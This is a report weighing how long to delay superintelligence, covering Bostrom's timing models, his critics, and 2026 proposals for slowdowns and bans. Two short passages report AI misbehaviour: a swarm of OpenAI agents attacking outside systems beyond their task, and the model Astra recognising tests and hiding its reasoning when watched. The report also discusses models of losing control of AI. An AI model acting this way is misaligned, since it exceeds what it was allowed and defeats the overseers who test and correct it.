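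Doubling Bostrom's death rate to 5% a year makes less difference. At a 20% launch risk, the best pause would still be more than half a year. With 8.2 billion people, that death rate means 410 million deaths a year, compared with about 62 million now. Only something like a world war could cause that many. The biological risk in the survey is much smaller. Even if every extra epidemic killed a tenth of humanity, expected deaths would rise by about ten million a year.

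Bostrom's tables for these cases show how long to stay in a period of higher mortality. Because they keep the arrival date fixed, they don't show whether developers should hurry to reach that period, as he advises in his motto.

### What specialised systems could do in the meantime

Pausing work on superintelligence would not necessarily stop medical AI. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could come from weaker AI, from specialised uses of a powerful system that its developers don't fully release, or from ordinary research. He considers this more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

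Partial progress during a pause also changes how long people should be willing to wait. The table starts from a launch risk of 20% and today's actual death rate, and assumes that a successful launch still ends ageing.

| Deaths prevented without superintelligence | Break-even risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 11 years |
| 10% | 5.4% | 12 years |
| 25% | 4.4% | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.8% | 19 years |

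The calculation somewhat overstates these waits, because it holds the death rate constant and assumes that the medical gains arrive immediately. Even so, preventing a tenth of deaths, or about six million a year, lengthens the best wait by only a year. Specialised AI makes waiting much more attractive only if it prevents a large share of deaths or makes a treatment for ageing look likely.

Narrow systems already do some of this work. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the specialised models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics, so this kind of benefit could continue while general AI is delayed.

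This kind of capability also worries biosecurity experts. Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model trained on high-quality biological data can design new phages or toxins, whereas general AI needs enormous computing power. A pause that limited only the largest training runs would not affect such models, so both their medical benefits and their dangers would remain. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

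## Whether only people now alive should count

Bostrom's model of ordinary death leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet, which greatly affects the break-even risk. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the break-even risk is 6.0% when we count living people's deaths at today's actual rate. It is about 0.7%, on Ord's estimates, when we count only humanity's survival.

Bostrom used to be the best-known advocate of counting everyone. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* takes the impersonal view and argues that advanced technology could support enormous numbers of happy people across space, so each year of delay means that a great many good lives never happen. Bostrom still concludes that utilitarians should maximise safety, meaning the chance that people ever settle space, because delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He reckons that cutting existential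 risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ten million years is 1% of a future that lasts a billion years.

On that scale, the 62 million people who die each year hardly change the total. But the comparison doesn't justify waiting ten million years, because it holds every other danger fixed. At Ord's background hazard of 0.077% a year, about 13 years of waiting would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety, while at the superforecasters' 0.008% it would take about 125 years (own arithmetic). Delay is therefore still harmful on the impersonal view, because a lasting catastrophe could happen during the wait.

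The 2003 paper also considers the view that only people now alive count. On that view, speed matters as well as safety if some people alive today could survive long enough to benefit from the new technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published 23 years later, works out that case.

### The case for the living

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends counting mainly the people alive today. He points out that experts on housing policy still disagree about its effects over the next twenty or thirty years. He also argues that nobody would accept a devastating war now on the basis of calculated benefits over the next billion years. He thinks we should judge AI as we judge other policies, by the effects we can predict.

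He also argues that extinction by AI differs from extinction by asteroid. The machines that killed everyone would presumably build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. That would be a disaster for eight billion people, but intelligent life would still have a future. Some people reply that such machines might feel nothing, which would make their civilisation worthless. Barnett thinks this wrongly assumes that only biological brains can have moral value. Supporters of delay would also have to show that delay changes the far future permanently, since it might only postpone a world run by AI.

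A supporter of Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the moral point more bluntly in a comment on the web version. He argues that if there are more than 10²³ possible future people, giving each of them real weight makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing, and he doesn't take seriously a moral theory that does this.

The claim that we can't predict effects on the far future is right for most policies but weak for extinction. If everyone dies in 2030, we can predict that nobody will be alive in 3026, even though we can't predict how people would otherwise live then. Estimating whether a delay would prevent extinction is hard, but someone who counts only people now alive needs that estimate too.

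In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives 8.2 billion people 1,400 years each. At the 2025 rate of 132 million births a year and 73 years per life, people born over the next 1,200 years or so would live as many years in total, so the case for future people doesn't depend on humanity lasting billions of years. The table uses different weights for humanity's survival relative to the gain for people now alive. The calculations are this report's own and assume today's death rate, Ord's background hazard and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year.

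| Weight of humanity's survival | Years of future births this represents | Break-even risk | Best wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6.0% | 11 years |
| Equal to the gain for the living | 1,200 | 3.5% | 17 years |
| Ten times as much | 12,000 | 1.2% | 27 years |
| A hundred times as much | 120,000 | 0.8% | 31 years |
| Only survival counts | no limit | 0.7% | 31 years |

Someone who expects humanity to last another 12,000 years, a small fraction of the time it has already existed, and counts those future people equally will reach an answer close to the impersonal one. The argument about machine successors doesn't change this much unless one is nearly certain of it. A 50% chance that the machines' future would be as good as ours halves the weight, which raises the third row only from 1.2% to 1.7%. Barnett can still refuse to give future people equal weight, but then he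 is relying on a moral judgment and no longer on the difficulty of prediction.

He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime (at the current rate, it would be about 620 million). These examples are far apart. About 0.76% of people die each year, so even if AI would have saved all of them, a one-year delay saves lives overall if it lowers launch risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. McAleese guessed that each year of delay would lower the risk by one point, in which case someone who cares only about people now alive should still want to wait.

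Barnett reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He says planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safe through wide use, as people saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a reasonable account of failures that people survive, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so these examples are weak evidence about extinction risk, which matters most here.

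### Is delay a harm?

Readers of Bostrom's paper argued about a milder version of Andreessen's charge of murder. A supporter said that pausing AI would cause "grave harm" to billions of people. Another reader answered that cancer patients can sue a factory whose pollution made them ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure. The supporter replied that someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint harms the patient, and that a government that forces AI companies to stop also does harm.

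He is right that a ban, unlike a scientist's retirement, uses force. But the surgeon in his example endangers only the patient. If the operation might kill everybody in the hospital, the person who stops it isn't a murderer, even if the patient dies as a result. The accusation of murder therefore depends on Andreessen's assumption that launch risk is close to zero.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks humanity should be able to refuse superintelligence, just as the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison can refuse an operation. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

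Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments on the web version. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision, but somebody can still work out the trade-offs to inform it, and that the same kind of analysis is useful for AI, whoever ought to decide. He expects processes that aren't "maximally legitimate" to determine the outcome anyway, so he thinks the main question may be which way people should nudge them.

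This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand, which is about launching without permission. Expecting someone else to launch without permission doesn't justify doing it. But Häggström's demand has a difficulty too, because people who would die during a pause haven't consented to the pause either. A worldwide vote could settle both questions of consent, but no existing institution could hold one.

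### What people want

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their wishes. Suppose you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He doubts that they would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. They would ask what you had been smoking. To reply that such people are confused about what they really want would be paternalism, and he rejects that when the price is a 95% chance of killing everyone. (Bostrom's model recommends launching at once from a 95% risk only if waiting would bring no safety progress at all.)

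Bostrom concedes part of this. He agrees that his calculation leaves out some of people's wishes, including that the world not end, and says these belong in the analysis of existential risk that he "lamely" set aside. This concession is important because a person-affecting view can count what living people care about as well as how long they live. If they want humanity to continue, its survival matters for their sake, even if possible future people count for nothing, and the answer moves down the table above.

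It is unclear how much people now alive want humanity to continue. Defenders of the paper point to falling birth rates and to politics that is nearly always about the living as signs that this desire is weak. A critic points to nuclear waste rules written with future centuries in mind, and is sure that almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe. One defender cites Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked without any prompting don't judge extinction to be uniquely bad. But in the same research, more people judged it uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. People seem to care about humanity's future, though this concern is easy to overlook until somebody raises the subject.

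Surveys about AI rarely include anything close to the question Häggström imagines. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause extinction within a decade or two, and whether AI progress should speed up, continue as it is, slow down or pause indefinitely. Neither question included centuries of extra life in return for the risk, so the answers can't show how much risk people would accept to live that long.

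Better evidence comes from a study Bostrom cites of elderly hospital patients. When first asked, most would give up no more than one month in twelve (about 8%) for excellent health, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. People answering on the patients' behalf underestimated how unwilling they were to trade time for health. If these patients treated a risk of death like an equal loss of time, most would accept no more than about an 8% chance of dying in return for excellent health. That is hard to reconcile with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which predicts that people in poor health will accept more risk for a better life. However, the study didn't offer anyone a longer life, which is the source of most of the gain in Bostrom's model.

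### Old and young

In the model, people differ mainly in how likely they are to die before the launch. The next table (own arithmetic) uses rough American death rates, which double with every eight years of age, and again assumes that launch risk falls by 10% a year.

| Age | Chance of dying this year | Break-even risk | Best wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 17 years |
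| 50 | 0.4% | 3% | 9.5 years |
| 70 | 2% | 15% | 1.5 years |
| 85 | 9% | 46% | none |

The results differ more by age here than in the earlier estimates based on years of life left, because those estimates spread a young person's risk of dying evenly over a lifetime. A healthy 30-year-old can wait a decade with little risk of dying and benefit from most of the safety progress.

Serious illness has the same effect as old age. For a 30-year-old with a disease that kills half its patients within a year, the break-even risk is about 87%. But that figure holds only if the cure arrives on launch day. If treatments take ten years to reach patients, this person has almost no chance of living to receive one, and an early launch mostly puts their remaining months at risk.

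The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so about half of all people would do best with a wait of roughly 17 years or more. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in poor countries, where more young adults die. At the same launch risk, the best wait was 8 to 11 years in the models that treat everyone as one average person. If Häggström's majority voted purely in its own interest, it would probably choose a longer wait than that.

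People may not vote that way. Bostrom notes that they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that some want an early launch for profit or glory. Polls show no clear pattern by age. YouGov found that 62% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those 65 and older. The age groups differed less on how likely they thought the end was, so optimism alone doesn't explain why older people were less concerned. This is consistent with older people having less to lose. But another American survey estimated that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although most of them still agreed.

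### How the paper gets quoted

Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom sets the impersonal view aside a "deniability clause". He thinks it allows a motte-and-bailey, in which someone promotes the bold claim that we should hurry and, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral assumption. A reader of the web version similarly predicted that people would repeat the surgery metaphor and "swift to harbor" without the assumption. Bostrom replied that this was plausible and that much of his other work had the same problem.

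Early coverage of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* varied in accuracy. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract with its moral assumption included. *READY, FIRE, AIM* (2026), a column in the Pagosa Daily Post, a small Colorado newspaper, misread the paper when it introduced it as "a much more optimistic view of superintelligence". Bostrom argues that existing people have more to gain from superintelligence than his earlier work considered, not that it is safer than he used to think.

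His own wording makes the mistake easier to make. He writes in the conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without adding that this depends on counting only the living. One critic in the comments pointed out this dependence, but wrongly added that the choice of moral view settles the answer and the rest is "fancy dress-up work". Even on the person-affecting view, someone who starts from a 20% risk should wait around a decade at the actual death rate.

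Bostrom also asked whether his earlier papers deserved the same criticism, since the impersonal view is even further from how governments make decisions. Häggström, at least, has been consistent. In a 2016 book he said he was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take literally Bostrom's impersonal calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He especially worries that the new paper will encourage Amodei to race ahead, though Amodei has since asked for a slowdown.

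### Trading most lives for a few long ones

Bostrom's 97% threshold applies to the expected share of people killed as well as to the chance of extinction. A reader of the web version argued that the model therefore also implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain to give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous.

The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse than this massacre, because the massacre's survivors could have children, while a failed launch would leave nobody alive. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations and rejects the massacre should therefore reject the gamble too.

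Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model calculates only the effect on life expectancy, and he built the later models because this one leaves out so much. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the expected numbers are the same. The killings would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

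His first point is correct, but the objection still applies to the later models at lower risks, as the reader noted. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. At the actual death rate, it is when the risk reaches about 12%, which means roughly 950 million expected deaths (own arithmetic). The point about killing and allowing people to die helps a bystander more than a developer, because the developer would be launching the system. Equality is a poor reason to prefer the gamble, since a failed launch would make people equal only by killing everyone.

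Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way, each risking extinction for a chance of immortality. If ten generations had each accepted a 6% risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 54% chance of surviving them all (own arithmetic). Bostrom's defenders can answer that earlier generations had no realistic prospect of ending ageing, and that the first success would have removed the reason to gamble again. That answer works only if a successful AI launch ends ageing, because otherwise the next generation would have the same reason to gamble.

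## A short slowdown compared with a permanent ban

In the autumn of 2026, companies and politicians proposed measures ranging from a two-week delay to a permanent ban. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless credited to a source. They use today's death rate of about 0.75% a year and a population of 8.2 billion.

### The proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that slowing AI enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He accepts much of the accelerationist premise. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He changed his mind about speed because AI now does much of the work of building the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's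 agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task.

Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed it. Earlier in the year, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a more cautious letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

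The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The main limit it proposes is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

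Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promised 14-day waits extremely weak and wants the company to stop altogether. He calculates that the promise would gain 84 days if Anthropic is six models away from losing control. The gain would be smaller if Anthropic made progress during each wait, which it could do by continuing to work with its older models.

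### What two years would have to achieve

Suppose that AI would prevent every death from the day of its launch. If q₀ is the launch risk today, q₁ is the risk after a delay, and d is the share of people who die during the delay, then delaying saves lives when

q₀ − q₁ > d × (1 − q₁).

Over two years, d, the share of people who die while waiting, is about 1.5%. If launch risk is 10% after the delay, the delay must have lowered that risk by more than 1.35 percentage points to be worthwhile. The threshold is slightly below 1.5 points because a tenth of the people who died while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. For someone who counts only a catastrophic hazard of 0.1% a year, a two-year delay adds 0.2% of risk, so launch risk must fall by about 0.2 percentage points to offset it.

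Shorter delays need much less. The table again assumes a launch risk of 10% afterwards.

| Delay | Ordinary deaths meanwhile | Required cut, all deaths preventable | Required cut, 0.1% hazard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.08 points | 0.01 points |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.17 points | 0.02 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.68 points | 0.09 points |
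| Two years | 125 million | 1.35 points | 0.18 points |

If AI prevented only a tenth of these deaths, the required cut would be a tenth of the one in the third column. A 14-day wait by one company would cause few of these deaths, because it would barely delay anyone else's launch.

The same condition shows how fast safety research has to go for two years to be worthwhile:

| Launch risk today | Required yearly fall, all deaths preventable | Required yearly fall, 0.1% hazard only |
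|---|---|---|
| 1% | impossible | 10% |
| 5% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Anyone who puts launch risk below 1.5% can reject a two-year delay on these numbers, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't make up for the deaths during the delay. That is consistent with Andreessen's position, though the calculation assumes AI would prevent nearly every death. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a large survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If that is the launch risk, it would have to fall by 7–16% a year to justify the delay. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster much higher, at 50%, if companies press ahead as fast as they can, as thezvi recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. At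 that level of risk, almost any useful research would justify the delay.

### How much risk two years would remove

Nobody has measured how much a short slowdown would help safety research. Amodei argues that it would help more now than in 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight". Gan thinks this is a reason for optimism, but that it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

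If each year of delay cuts the risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, a two-year delay would cut it by two points, enough to justify the delay at any launch risk above 2%. The AI Futures Project is much more hopeful. In its example, a government that caps the risk each company may take cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause.

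The timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its length. In Bostrom's phased model, safety research is slow until a system is ready to launch, then speeds up for about 16 months. If launch risk is 10% and research cuts it by 5% a year before the system is ready, waiting two years now lowers the risk by about one point, which is too little to justify the wait. Waiting two years once the system is ready lowers it by about five points. Amodei's case for slowing down now therefore depends on current models being similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn what they need to know.

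It may also be hard to tell whether a slowdown has reduced the risk. Rodriguez says testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She says the testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If researchers can't measure launch risk to within tens of percentage points, they can't confirm that a two-year slowdown has lowered it by 1.35 points.

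thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how he would discover that he was wrong. The complaint is fair. But the required cut is small, so a supporter of a two-year slowdown doesn't have to show that the research will succeed completely.

### Two models of pacing

Gan's two papers from November 2026 describe the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

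In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe near 1% or below and to keep every stage of development within a year of its original date. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for that limit, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes 17 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. The original schedule plus the one-year delay comes to 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

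The plan that starts with pure safety research benefits from growing computing power, which quadruples every year in the scenario. After a year, an eighth of the computing power can do research that would have taken half of it at the start. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, customers get no AI services for the first two years and lose 13% of the five-year value. Rodriguez argues that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, but this company's customers could not, including any medical researchers among them. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss needs 7.5 months of pure safety work and loses 4.1% of the five-year value.

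The paper on prizes compares three companies competing without a limit to the same companies under a common limit on the computing power each spends on making AI more capable. Under the limit that is best for the companies jointly, development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. The companies race mostly because each wants to win the market, and partly because each considers only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe. Gan finds that the White House accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, wouldn't slow the race because it sets up audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

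Gan finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the danger falls much less than under a common rule. People who all want a global pause disagree about whether companies should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that pressing safety-minded companies to do so damages humanity's chances if the race continues without them. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop. Gan's result supports Alexander's doubts about how much a lone stop would achieve, but it doesn't settle whether it is acceptable for anyone to keep building.

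In both papers, the only danger of waiting comes from AI systems already in use. Both leave out deaths from old age, as well as wars and pandemics. Gan shows that if every model were equally dangerous to keep in use and building new ones added no danger, slower development would increase the total risk. He assumes instead that half of the danger at full speed comes from the advances themselves.

Adding ordinary deaths changes his results less than one might expect. The common rule delays the end of the period by 51 months, during which about 265 million people would die, or 3.2% of those now alive, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe by 71 percentage points. Even if AI would have prevented all those deaths, the delay saves lives as long as losing control of AI would kill more than about one person in twenty.

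The trouble is where the 71 points come from. The main inputs to the paper on prizes are:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance with a 12-month pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Growth of computing power | doubles every six months | assumed, in line with the past trend in AI training |
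| Danger from systems already in use | half of the total | assumed |
| Computing power spent on capability research | half | assumed |
| Strength of competition | set to make companies choose that half | fitted |

The third row sets how productive safety research is, so the model can't also be evidence that it is productive. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. He also reports a 25% case, but no strength of competition reproduces the racing he assumes if the full-speed risk is below about 12%. The model therefore can't represent the view of the median researcher in the survey, whose estimate was 5–10%.

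### A ban with no end date

Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. According to Noahpinion, Sanders's September draft included 20-year prison sentences for people who work on the technology.

A two-year delay would take away the chance of being saved from at most 1.5% of the people now alive, while a permanent ban would take it from all of them except those whom other medicine saves. If yearly deaths rise steadily from 62 million to the UN's projection of 123 million in 2100, about 7 billion people will die by then. Bostrom's 97% threshold applies to the choice of whether to ban AI permanently.

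The background hazard also accumulates, but how much depends on which estimate is right. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years without superintelligence. The chance is 46% at Ord's 0.077% and 92% at the superforecasters' 0.008%. So a person who trusts the superforecasters, and cares only whether humanity survives the next thousand years, could reasonably prefer a ban to launching today at a 10% risk. Launching after a few decades of successful safety research would still be better than either.

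Amodei's objections to a pause apply to different policies. His worry that authoritarian states would build AI first applies to a pause that leaves them out, while the benefits of AI are a reason against any permanent stop. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

### If a pause never ended

A temporary pause could become a lasting ban that nobody voted for. wolajacy's LessWrong essay suggests that frightened investors would leave and be slow to return. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. One is that a pause presented as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever making it permanent.

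Most of Bostrom's other items would change the inputs to the timing models. Launch risk would fall more slowly if rules produced paperwork instead of safety, or if a military exemption moved AI into secret projects. A recession that turns people against each other, or countries accusing one another of cheating, would raise the background hazard. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one they needed more. Bostrom gives no probability for any of these and also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research.

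One item on the list is a reason to think a pause would not be permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause until people could run superintelligence on home computers, where no government could control it. That would be a terrible way for a pause to end, but it fits Katja Grace's expectation that development would restart.

In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed them under safety rules the following year. Many countries banned human cloning around 2000, and those bans have lasted. There was much more demand for combining DNA than for cloning people. Demand for AI is enormous, so the DNA case is the closer parallel, although a frightening accident could change that.

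Even a small chance of permanence matters a great deal. If p is the chance that a two-year pause never ends, the pause saves lives only when

(1 − p)(1 − d)(1 − q₁) > 1 − q₀.

This treats a permanent pause as a complete loss for people now alive, which slightly overstates the loss because they would still live their ordinary 40 years out of a possible 1,400. If the launch risk after the pause is 10%, each percentage point of p, the chance that the pause becomes permanent, adds about 0.9 points to the required cut in launch risk. A 5% chance raises the required cut from 1.35 points to 5.8.

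A two-year pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is no higher than the figure in the table. In the last column, only humanity's long-run survival counts, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. A permanent pause is then as bad as extinction because the hazard eventually ends humanity.

| Launch risk today | Deaths count, risk falls 10% a year | Deaths count, risk halves every year | Only survival counts, risk falls 10% a year |
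|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not worthwhile at all | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 15% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 15% | 42% | 16% |

If someone puts launch risk at 10% and expects research to lower it by a tenth each year, a 1% chance that a short pause becomes permanent is enough to make the pause a mistake, if deaths from delay count. That chance is a stronger argument against a short pause than the deaths during it. Bostrom and wolajacy are right to raise it, though neither shows that the chance is as high as 1%.

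The table treats the chance that a pause becomes permanent as unrelated to the risk of launching, so it makes a permanent pause look worse than it probably would be. A pause is most likely to last if researchers keep finding that superintelligence is dangerous, and in that case never launching gives up less. If launch risk has stayed at 90%, for example, a permanent pause gives up only a 10% chance of success.

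The long delay that wolajacy's mechanism implies would also do less harm than a permanent stop. Suppose a two-year pause turns into 20 years, and launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Allowing for the rising death rate of an ageing population, a person alive today would have about a 78% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% if the launch were today. The chance drops to 64% if safety research stops too, so a pause that ends late is a serious loss mainly in that case.

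The argument also relies on a cure for ageing. If a successful launch adds only 20 years of life, each percentage point of chance that the slowdown becomes permanent adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the required cut in risk.

A slowdown's design affects how likely it is to become permanent. Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period ends by default, although he would let a government agency extend it substantially. Common Dreams says he also proposes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. A threshold has no end date, and if models can recognise tests, companies may never be able to prove they have met it. A rule meant to slow AI development would then stop it permanently.
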